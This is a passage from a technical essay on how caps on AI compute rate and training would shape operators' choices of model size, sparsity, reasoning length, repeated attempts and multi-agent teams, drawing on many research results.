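A cap on the achieved rate corresponds to the middle row, so small models regain part of their advantage. A cap on rated capacity, which also counts waiting chips, is closer to the bottom row, so the 14-billion threshold is a better guide under that cap. Under an achieved cap, the best size is probably smaller if the operator can afford the extra chips.

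Sparse attention also helps small models. When Sadhukhan and colleagues added it, the three smallest models became the best choice over a wider range of budgets. An idealised version that always finds the most relevant tokens raised the share of problems solved by up to 60 percentage points at low budgets and by about 5 at high ones. A practical version that selects whole blocks of tokens matched full attention with about a ninth of the resources. Since DeepSeek's newer models use sparse attention, a threshold measured with full attention is probably too high for them.

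A model can also reason in chunks and carry only part of its text from each chunk into the next. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) did this with chunks of 8,000 tokens. Because the model has to reread the text it carries over, the method used slightly more FLOP than ordinary reasoning up to about 30,000 tokens and less after that.

The results in *Kinetics* come from two families of models, and differences in training could have affected the results. They also depend on the assumption that a data centre serves many streams at once. For someone running a single stream at home, reading the weights can take most of the time, so a small model is more attractive.

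### Weights that need no arithmetic

A cap on FLOP/s favors mixture-of-experts models the most. Inactive weights take up memory but need no arithmetic, so a developer can make the model much larger without using more FLOP/s. The table shows three open models at 100 tokens per second with short contexts. The last column shows how many streams would fit under the cap if each token used all the weights.

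| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Streams under the cap | Streams if all weights were active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 170 million | 17 million |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 80 billion | 3 billion | 170 million | 6 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14 million | 750,000 |

The two smaller models use the same compute per token, even though one has nearly three times as many weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) has about 49 billion active parameters, so at short contexts it uses only about a third more compute per token than R1.

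Inactive weights mainly add to the memory a model needs. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than eight H100s can hold. Models with inactive weights also need large batches to use the chips fully, so a cap on rated capacity favours them less.

Making a model sparser, so that each token uses a smaller share of the weights, seems to improve its predictions. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted a scaling law to mixture-of-experts models and found that greater sparsity lowered the loss at every training budget. The best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones. On this evidence, a cap on FLOP/s would push developers toward sparser models, which they already have reason to build.

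However, a model with lower loss can be worse at reasoning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models on 125 billion tokens each, with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active for each token. Adding inactive experts always improved results on tests of factual knowledge and common sense, but on mathematics problems it helped only up to a point. After that, accuracy fell even though the training loss kept improving.

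Among models with the same training loss, those with more active experts also reasoned better. Programming tests showed a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning and voting over 128 attempts improved the mathematics scores, but neither removed the decline. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers some theoretical support, since one part of the error in its analysis depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total.

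This suggests that inactive weights are better at storing knowledge than at replacing computation. But in large models, reasoning may not start to decline until the total parameter count is much higher. Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for the amount of data they used. At the same ratio, the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 would correspond to 750 billion parameters. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more data could make sparser models better at reasoning.

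### Adding a cap on training

A developer that has reached a limit on training compute can't make up for a smaller model with more training, so choosing a smaller size means accepting a weaker model. In the example of the 30-billion-parameter model, matching its capability at a quarter of the size takes 2.9 times the training compute.

Aguirre's training limit of 10^27 FLOP would constrain developers little, though. At 20 tokens per parameter, it allows a model with 2.9 trillion active parameters, trained on 58 trillion tokens. The rate cap would then allow about 170,000 streams at 100 tokens per second. A developer could instead train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1,700 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as Llama 3 had, but would probably run out of good text long before reaching the training limit. A training limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow the 100-billion-parameter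 model only 17 trillion tokens.

Distillation would not avoid Aguirre's training limit, because the large model's training would count towards the small model's total. If a law counted only a model's own training run, developers could use distillation to get around it.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied almost the same problem as a developer would face under both caps:

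maximise accuracy, subject to 6ND ≤ training budget and 2Nk ≤ inference budget

Here k is the number of attempts at each question. The model was fitted to 106 small language models with 5 to 901 million parameters. At equal budgets, the best choice was to train a much smaller model than the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter recommends, on far more data, and to make more attempts at each question.

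On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, while the best model trained by the usual rule, with 455 million, scored 27.3%. The inference budget allowed the small model 27 attempts and the larger one 2. Smaller models also scored higher on the other seven tests, and on three of those tests their advantage remained after further training.

This is good evidence that a training cap does not remove the advantage of small models, but the size of the effect may differ in other settings. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so the result applies directly only to tasks where someone can easily check the answers. Roberts and colleagues also did not count the compute used by attention, and several scores were below 2%. All the models they trained were far smaller than the ones a cap would affect.

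Reinforcement learning uses part of the same training budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of compute to spend on it rises with total compute, while the amount of ordinary training data stays close to the Chinchilla recommendation for the remaining compute. This would leave less room for training small models on extra text. The estimate covers budgets only up to 10^21 FLOP, a millionth of Aguirre's limit.

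*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) reviewed this kind of research and found no balance between model size and inference effort that is best in general. The best balance depends on the task, how the researchers measure success and which costs they count.

### Sending easy steps to a small model

An operator can route requests among models of different sizes, so that a large model runs only on the hard ones. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI's GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model, depending on how complex the request is and which tools it needs.

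Suppose a model with 10 billion active parameters writes 90% of the tokens and one with a trillion writes the rest. The average is about 2.2×10^11 FLOP per token, so the cap allows 460 million tokens per second, nine times as many as with the large model alone. The large model still uses over 90% of the compute, so making the small model smaller would add little output. Output would nearly double if the small model took over half of the difficult tokens that the large model now writes.

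Switching models in the middle of a task can undo much of the compute saving. Two models normally can't share a KV cache, so the second has to process the whole context from the start.

*Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) proposes having a small model do the long reasoning and a large model read it and write a short answer. This saves time on ordinary hardware because the large model can read the reasoning tokens in parallel. But it doesn't reduce total FLOP, because reading takes about as much arithmetic as writing and the small model's arithmetic is additional.

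Under an achieved cap, it would be better for the small model to pass on a summary. Suppose, with the same two model sizes, that the small model reasons for 10,000 tokens and writes a 500-token summary, and the large model uses the summary to write a 200-token answer. The total is about 1.6×10^15 FLOP, compared with 2×10^16 if the large model does everything. But the summary might leave out the step where the small model went wrong.

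### Smaller models are also faster

If a cap on compute rate favors small models, it also favors fast ones, because smaller models can run faster. By the square-root rule, a model a hundredth the size can run about ten times as fast. At top speed, each stream then needs a tenth of the FLOP/s, so the same cap allows ten times as many streams.

In a less extreme example with existing models, Erdil's simple formula puts the top speed on H100s at 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 234 for Llama 3 70B. With short contexts, a cap of 10^20 achieved FLOP/s would allow 6.5 million streams of the smaller model or 3.1 million of the larger one, each running at its model's top speed. Switching to the smaller model would therefore give an operator about twice as many streams, each about four times as fast.

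A small model that writes faster finishes sooner only if it doesn't need too many extra tokens. If a model a hundredth the size writes ten times as fast but needs ten times as many tokens, it finishes at the same time as the large model and uses a tenth of the compute. If it needs only three times as many tokens, it finishes in 30% of the time. Aguirre originally wanted to limit the rate so that people could keep up with AI systems, but his cap would encourage operators to choose faster-thinking models for tasks that small models can do.

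## When does longer reasoning beat more independent attempts?

An operator with one hard problem can run a single attempt that reasons for 100,000 tokens, or run ten attempts of 10,000 tokens each and pick one answer. Both use the same number of operations, except that the long attempt needs more for attention. The long attempt does better when each step of the solution depends on the one before. If each short attempt has some chance of success and the operator can tell which one succeeded, running ten does better.

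Ten attempts run in parallel need ten times the FLOP/s of a single chain ten times as long, but for a tenth of the time.

### Why some problems need many steps in a row

The transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models, has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the question is. Writing tokens allows more steps because each new pass can build on the tokens already written. A chain of 1,000 tokens allows about a thousand times as many sequential steps as a single pass.

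Suppose someone shuffles five cups with a long list of swaps and asks where each cup ends up. Each step is easy for a model that writes down the new order after every swap. If the model has to answer at once, it must work out the combined effect of all the swaps within its fixed number of layers, which is probably impossible once the list is long enough.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from writing before it answers. Their results depend on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

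| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Also tasks like following the cups |
| About n² | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve if its size grows no faster than some power of the input length n. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no reasoning problem for which a chain of only log n tokens would help.

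The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer. Its attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects, one of its normalisation steps is more flexible than usual, and its numbers gain digits slowly as the text grows. The negative results assume that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it, which most computer scientists believe but no one has proved. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, and a chain of n³ tokens may take too much compute.

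Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied a more realistic model whose numbers have a fixed precision. Without a chain of thought, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, an even smaller class. With T tokens of reasoning, it can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, provided that the list of numbers representing each token gets longer in line with log n.

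Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. One was addition that wraps around like a clock, which is easy to do in parallel. The other three were combining permutations (the cup problem), repeated squaring and working out the output of a circuit. On these three, the models needed many layers or failed without a chain, but a few layers were enough with one. Training can therefore find such solutions, at least when the examples spell out the steps.

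*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves minimum chain lengths for multiplication, finding a median, finding a route through a network, and deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones. The proofs don't rely on the conjecture, but they assume a less realistic transformer, in which each attention head can look at only one earlier token at a time.

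### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

These theorems concern artificial tasks. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) argues that many useful tasks have the same structure, so more parallel computation alone won't solve them. In its example, a solver can fill in many squares of an easy Sudoku independently, but each square in a hard one depends on others. Adding solvers therefore doesn't finish the hard puzzle sooner, even if it takes the same total work as many easy ones.

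"The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" defines a problem as parallel if a network of manageable width can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the log of the input size, and as inherently serial otherwise. Its hypothesis is that predicting the motion of many colliding bodies, making a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial. The argument is strong for some of the physical examples. Billiard balls can imitate any computer, so a general shortcut for predicting their positions would also be a shortcut for every other computation.

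The case for mathematics is weaker. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the theory covers only the worst case. A parallel method might solve most of the questions people actually ask, or give a good enough approximation. They also assume that some problems in P are inherently serial, which is widely believed but unproved. For problems harder than those in P, the amount of computation matters more than its order. These problems include many searches in which separate attempts are useful.

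One of the paper's theorems shows that if a diffusion model's network has a fixed depth, extra passes over the same block don't let it solve inherently serial problems. A diffusion model that writes several blocks in order can still use the earlier blocks as steps in a chain of reasoning. But a diffusion model that writes text unusually fast may get fewer useful serial steps than its tokens per second suggest.

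### One long chain against exponentially many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) directly compares longer reasoning with more independent attempts. The model is given a list of links that form two separate networks and must pick which of two end points is connected to the starting point. Guessing is right half the time.

They prove in their first theorem that one sufficiently long chain can always solve the task. Chains of a fixed length can't, even if the operator takes a majority vote over many of them and the number of chains grows as any power of the network's size. Counting votes is itself a shallow computation, so combining many shallow chains with a vote is still shallow. This proof relies on a conjecture similar to the one above.

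The other theorems assume that a model explores a network by looking up the neighbours of one point at a time, and that the number of lookups is proportional to the chain's length. In the simplest case, each network is a single path of L links. L − 1 lookups always give the right answer, but with fewer than about half as many, the model is right exactly 50% of the time, and a vote among even a million such chains is no more accurate.

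In a harder case, the path has d sections, each with a short route of l links and a long route of 2l links. A chain with slightly more than 2ld lookups almost always succeeds. With slightly fewer than 1.5ld, a chain's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as d grows. If the chain is shortened by about a quarter, the operator must therefore run exponentially many chains in d to compensate. Mirtaheri and colleagues say their lookup model has no direct theoretical backing, but it predicted their experimental results well.

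They trained small transformers with four layers on networks that also had dead ends. A model that wrote out its whole search, including wrong turns, solved every task with five sections. One trained to write only the shortest route solved none, because it had to guess at each junction. The chance of guessing every junction correctly is:

1 ÷ (3 × 4^(d − 1))

With five sections, an attempt has a 1 in 768 chance of being correct, so it takes about 530 attempts to have an even chance of finding at least one correct route. Each additional section quadruples the number of attempts needed. On networks with three sections, the success rate of repeated attempts closely matched this formula.

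Three general models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly. They needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, and voting helped only beyond that point. In the small models, spending a fixed number of tokens on a longer chain always worked better than spending them on more attempts. *Let Me Think!* makes a more cautious claim in its discussion, which is that adding attempts becomes more efficient once chains are so long that extending them helps little.

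### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows 5 million parallel attempts at one problem if the model has 100 billion active parameters and each attempt runs at 100 tokens per second. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens and has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, a batch takes 100 seconds and has a 99% chance of containing at least one correct answer.

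An average success rate can make repeated attempts look better than they are. Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems in a test on its first try. If every problem has a 2% chance of being solved on each try, the model solves 87% of them within 100 attempts. If half the problems have a 4% chance and the rest have none, it solves only 49% within 100 attempts, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%. Serial problems that need longer chains than the model writes would be among those with no chance.

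### Recognising the right answer

A correct answer among a hundred is useful only if someone can find it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the success rate as a product:

success = chance that any attempt is right × chance of choosing a right one if there is one

For a formal proof or a program with thorough tests, the second factor can be close to 1. With an imperfect check, the errors soon dominate. Suppose the operator keeps trying until the check accepts an answer, and the check accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The accepted answer is then right with probability:

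p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

At p = 2%, a check that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers gives 67% accuracy. If it accepts 10% of them, accuracy falls to 17%. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so spending more compute on attempts can't improve accuracy.

Majority voting needs no check, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are all different, the right answer can win a large vote, but if 40% of its attempts give the same wrong answer, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. At p = 2%, voting is nearly always useless. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, such as numbers, which rules out most programs and essays.

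Yang and colleagues tested how much the choice of selection method matters. Five inexpensive models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, each wrote three programs for 100 competition tasks. The same model then judged the three, and the token limit covered this judging too. Afterwards, the researchers applied other selection rules to the same programs:

| How the submitted program was chosen | Correct out of 500 |
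|---|---|
| Model wrote only one program | 419 |
| Model judged three | 376 |
| Model judged three, with the first kept if it chose none | 437 |
| Program that passed the most public examples | 453 |
| Perfect choice among the three | 457 |

Using the judge gave worse results than making a single attempt, mostly because the judge often returned no usable choice. Checking attempts against the examples printed in the task worked almost as well as a perfect judge, without running the model again. On mathematics problems, which have no such examples, judging gave the correct answer for 186 of 292 sets of attempts and voting for 182, a difference that could easily be chance.

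Checking an agent's work is harder still. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) looked at scores the model GPT-5.6-luna gave to 180 recorded runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each of the 36 tasks had both successful and failed runs. The median gap in score was only 0.049, and for 14 tasks it was below 0.02, so a little noise could change which run ranked first.

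### Experiments at equal budgets

Tests that give both methods the same number of tokens have produced contradictory results. *L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models to reason for a requested length, and found that one longer chain nearly always beat a majority vote among shorter ones. Voting still improved on a single shorter chain, in some cases by more than 10%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks that require a model to carry out many simple steps without a mistake. It compared Gemma3, an open model from Google, answering after reasoning with a vote among several of the model's immediate answers, which together used as many tokens. Voting helped slightly, but reasoning did far better. This fits the theory well, since the steps depend on each other.

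*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the opposite. It tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on school and competition mathematics. With 16,000 tokens per question, parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than one chain that the software kept extending by adding the word "Wait", and about 47% more accurate than a chain forced to an exact length. Extending a chain sometimes lowered accuracy.

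*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared revising one answer up to 40 times with writing ten separate answers, using the open reasoning model QwQ and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. With the same number of tokens, separate answers were much more likely to include a correct one. For the model distilled from R1, revision stopped helping at about 10,000 tokens.

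The way the researchers lengthened the chain probably explains most of the disagreement. The models in *L1* had learned to use a longer allowance. In the experiments that favoured parallel attempts, the software made a model continue after it had already reached an answer, which mainly gave it a chance to change its mind. If revision corrects a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones, it raises accuracy only when:

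p < r ÷ (r + s)

If a model corrects 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its correct ones when it revises, revision raises its accuracy only if it starts below 67%. If it starts at 80%, revision lowers its accuracy by 2 percentage points. Longer reasoning therefore helps most on problems that the model still gets wrong, as long as it can recognise its errors.

Combining longer reasoning with independent attempts can work better than either alone. Snell and colleagues found that a certain ratio of revisions to independent attempts worked best on harder questions. Choosing the ratio by difficulty needed as little as a quarter of the compute that independent attempts alone did, though their model had been specially trained to revise its answers.

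Even for short programs, neither longer reasoning nor more attempts is always better. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt by the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with eight attempts by its ordinary version, using public tests to choose among the eight. The two versions have the same design and size.

| Programming test | More accurate | Time and energy |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | Reasoning, by 0.2 points or less | Eight attempts used about 2.3 times less |
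| HumanEval+ | Reasoning, by 1.3 points | Reasoning was 1.64 times as fast and used less energy |
| LiveCodeBench | Eight attempts, by 1.3 points | About the same |

These differences are small, and time and energy were measured on only 40 prompts per test. The results don't show that either approach is generally better for code.

Useful feedback may matter more than the choice between longer reasoning and more attempts. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), one model wrote a program and a reviewer sent back criticism. This loop solved 14 of 15 hard programming tasks with about 2,600 tokens each. Longer reasoning alone solved 13 with about 4,100, and a single short attempt solved 11 with about 1,400. This is only weak evidence, because the loop beat longer reasoning by one task in one run of the test.

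An operator with many problems also has to decide how much compute to give each one, and should probably not leave that decision to the model. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave models one token budget for a whole exam. The models used too many tokens on the early questions and took little account of how many points each question was worth. When told to plan first, they spread the tokens more evenly, but still not according to value or difficulty.

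### Running several chains and merging them

Some products combine long reasoning with parallel attempts. Google's Gemini Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, both launched in 2025, pursue several lines of reasoning on a question in parallel and return a single answer.

Merging can use a large part of the budget, since reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. If eight chains write 10,000 tokens each and a final pass reads all of them, the total doubles. If the final pass reads only a 500-token solution from each chain, the reading adds 5%.

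*Share More, Search Less* (2026) tests a method in which 8 to 128 chains pass useful findings to each other while they are still reasoning. This can save chains from repeating work, but it also makes them less independent, so a mistake can spread. The paper measures the time until the last chain finishes, which is the right measure for a merged answer because a vote among 128 chains may have to wait for one unusually long chain.

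### Very long tasks

An agent that works for hours makes many decisions, and a single bad one can ruin the result. Toby Ord, a philosopher, argued in 2025 that AI agents' success on long tasks roughly fits a constant rate of failure. He used measurements by METR, an organisation that compares agents with the time people need for the same tasks. If t is the time a person would need and h is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, then:

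chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with an h of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes.

If this is right, repeating a long task from the start wastes a lot of compute. An eight-hour task with a 1 in 256 chance of success takes 256 complete runs on average, the equivalent of 2,048 hours of work. If the operator can divide the task into eight one-hour stages and reliably test the result of each before continuing, each stage takes two attempts on average. The total is then 16 hours, which saves more than 99% of the compute.

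The formula assumes every error is fatal, so it underestimates agents that notice and repair their mistakes. If some tasks are easier to get wrong than others, success should fall more slowly at long lengths than a constant error rate predicts, because the long tasks that agents still complete are mostly those that are harder to get wrong. The formula also doesn't cover how success changes when an agent gets more tokens for the same task.

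*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) examined that question by making agents work on search, programming, reasoning and tool-use tasks until they had filled a set amount of context. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On search tasks, the open model Qwen3-235B improved significantly up to 112,000 tokens but not from there to 128,000. Agents often lost answers they had found with a smaller budget. Summaries of earlier work, or corrections from the stronger model GPT-5, raised scores but did not remove the plateau.

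The models date from 2025, so newer agents may level off later. How the software manages an agent's history also matters. DeepSeek-V3.2 did much better at web search when the software deleted its history and let it start again. This resembles making several attempts in a row, except that the agent decides when to stop.

Going from one run to four separate runs raised the share of tasks with at least one success by about 50% on average, but the agents often failed to choose the successful run, and GPT-5 was generally an even worse judge. This gain is also smaller than independence would suggest. If every task had a 40% chance of success on each run, four runs would solve 87% of the tasks, more than twice as many as one run. The agents were evidently failing many of the same tasks each time, and those tasks need a better agent or a different approach.

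Frequent self-review can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its work after every two turns, it completed only 55 of 160 office-style tasks in simulated apps, compared with 78 without reviews. Actions in those apps also persist, so the agent can't simply discard a bad attempt. Running many attempts and keeping the best is possible in programming, where an operator can give each of a hundred agents its own copy of a project, but not when the task is to send an email, because every attempt sends one.

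### What an operator would choose under a cap

| Task | Likely best use of the compute |
|---|---|
| Long calculation or simulation | One long chain |
| Program or proof that software can check | Chains long enough to have a chance, then many attempts |
| Question with a short answer and no check | A few chains of moderate length and a vote |
| Essay or plan that is hard to judge | One chain, or a larger model |
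| Agent task with a reliable test at each stage | One run, with repeated attempts at each stage |
| Agent task with irreversible actions | One run, with more reasoning before each action |

Without a deadline, the operator can make attempts one after another and stop at the first success. With p = 2% and a limit of 100 attempts, this succeeds 87% of the time and takes 43 attempts on average. Running all 100 at once to meet a deadline gives the same chance of success but uses more than twice the compute and up to 100 times the compute rate.

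A deadline also limits how long a chain of reasoning can be. At 100 tokens per second, a stream can write 60,000 tokens in ten minutes. If a serial problem needs 300,000, running five streams in parallel doesn't help, and the operator has to run one stream five times as fast. Under a cap on the achieved rate, that stream uses as much of the cap as five ordinary streams. Under a cap on rated capacity, it would use as much as about eleven, by Steinhardt's rule. An operator with serial problems and tight deadlines would therefore run fewer, faster agents, while one with checkable problems could meet the same deadlines with many agents at ordinary speed.

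## When does a team of agents beat one agent on the same compute?

A team of agents beats one agent on the same compute when the job splits into parts that need little communication, or when it involves more material than one agent can handle well. One agent usually does better when each step depends on the result of the last. Unlike agents that attempt the same problem independently, team members each do part of the job and exchange results, so a team's gain depends on how much of the job can be split.

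### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the basic argument in 1967 about machines with several processors. If a share f of a job can be split evenly among n agents and the rest can't be split at all, the team is faster than one agent by a factor of:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose one agent needs 100 hours for a job, and 90 of those hours can be split among several agents. Sixteen agents take 10 + 90/16 hours, or 15.6, so they finish 6.4 times as fast. A thousand agents take 10.1 hours. The other 10 hours of work can't be split, so no team can finish more than 10 times as fast as one agent.

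A faster agent also speeds up the part that can't be split. One agent that works 16 times as fast finishes the whole job in 6.25 hours. Under a cap on the achieved rate, it uses no more of the cap than 16 ordinary agents working at once. The operator should therefore make its agents as fast as it can before adding more.

Under a cap on rated capacity, speed costs more. By Steinhardt's rule, the chips that run k³ ordinary agents can run one agent k² times as fast. For the job that is 90% divisible, this gives:

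| Ordinary agents the chips could run | Speedup from using them as a team | Speedup from one fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 8.8 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 100 |

A small team of fast agents does better than either. Together, the two rules imply that the best number of agents is f ÷ (2(1 − f)), whatever the number of chips. This gives four or five agents for this job and about 50 for a job that is 99% divisible. With the chips for 16 ordinary agents, four agents that each run 2.5 times as fast finish this job 7.8 times as fast as one ordinary agent would.

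Current hardware can't deliver a hundredfold speedup, so an operator with a very large budget would still run many agents, each at top speed. A faster agent also waits just as long for its tools, whereas several agents can run different slow tests at the same time.

### What coordination costs

Amdahl's law doesn't account for the extra compute that agents use to work together. Every agent on a team has to read the shared instructions and files. If 16 agents each read 100,000 tokens of code, they process 1.6 million tokens, where one agent would process 100,000. They can share a KV cache for text that they all read first and in the same order, but not for text they read after their work diverges.

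Messages cost arithmetic too, because someone has to read them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, worked out the token cost of a debate in which K agents answer for T rounds and read each other's latest answers before each new round. One debate uses as many tokens as this number of separate attempts:

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

Here r is the answer's share of all the tokens in one attempt, including the prompt. With five agents, three rounds and an r of one half, a debate uses as many tokens as 35 attempts. With 50 agents, it uses as many as 2,600 attempts, which is 74 times as many tokens for ten times as many agents. A lead agent that collects all the results avoids this growth, but the other agents may then have to wait for the lead.

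Tokens per agent can be a misleading measure of a team's compute use, because a cap applies to the team's total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but the team's total kept rising with every agent added.

### Anthropic's research team

In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent plans a search and divides it among subagents. Each subagent searches with its own context, and the lead combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's own test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies, while the single agent searched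 slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

This comparison did not hold compute fixed. Anthropic says that its single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a web search benchmark, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic also says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. But a single agent might not be able to use four times as many, because its context would fill up. Separate contexts are therefore an advantage of a team, although a single agent can get part of the same benefit by deleting old text from its context.

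Running three to five subagents at once, each using several tools in parallel, also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But early versions wasted much of their effort. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead asked for research on a computer chip shortage without dividing up the topic, two subagents investigated the same supply chains. The lead also had to wait for its slowest subagent before continuing. Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for teams at the time, because fewer of its parts can run in parallel.

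### Which tasks gain from a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, team design and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared one agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs. The second had a lead agent, the third had agents that debated, and the fourth had both a lead agent and some direct messages between agents.

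| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. For a question about a merger, one agent could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third the effect on its operations, and the lead agent combined the findings. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished in three turns. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, one to the inventory and one to the crafting, though only the crafting agent was necessary.

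Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but their results suggest that they didn't match tokens, although they say they did. Single agents and teams with a lead agent both completed about 46% of tasks, yet the single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The gain in finance may come partly from that extra compute. The losses in Minecraft occurred despite it.

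In the same study, teams of separate agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times and teams with a lead 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that failures caused, not how much more often the teams failed. The separate agents failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for one agent.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible because a good agent leaves less room for improvement, but the evidence is only suggestive. The statistical effect weakened after a correction for the number of effects tested, and the office tasks were an exception. The two programming benchmarks used just 20 tasks per combination. The largest teams had nine agents, so we can't infer much from the study about swarms of thousands.

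### Comparisons at equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while it reasons. They tested four models from three families on questions that require combining several facts. The table gives average accuracy, with the best team design at each limit.

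| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

A limit of 100 tokens was too low for either arrangement to reason usefully. At every higher limit the single agent was slightly ahead, though the differences at the largest limits are too small to matter. The limits didn't count the text that agents read. Teams usually have to read more, so a cap that counted all operations would favour the single agent further.

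Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, which implies that a message summarising a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it has read. To test this, they replaced part of the text with random tokens. The single agent did better than a team that passed its work along in stages when they replaced 30% of the text, but the team did better at 70%. Teams may therefore help when the text is too confusing for a single agent to use well.

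Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies to see how much a team's advantage depended on what it was compared with. Teams beat a single quick answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and vote. Across 474 comparisons with repeated attempts or a matched budget, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was only 1.2 points in the 114 comparisons that deliberately matched some resource. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so these averages probably make teams look worse than they are.

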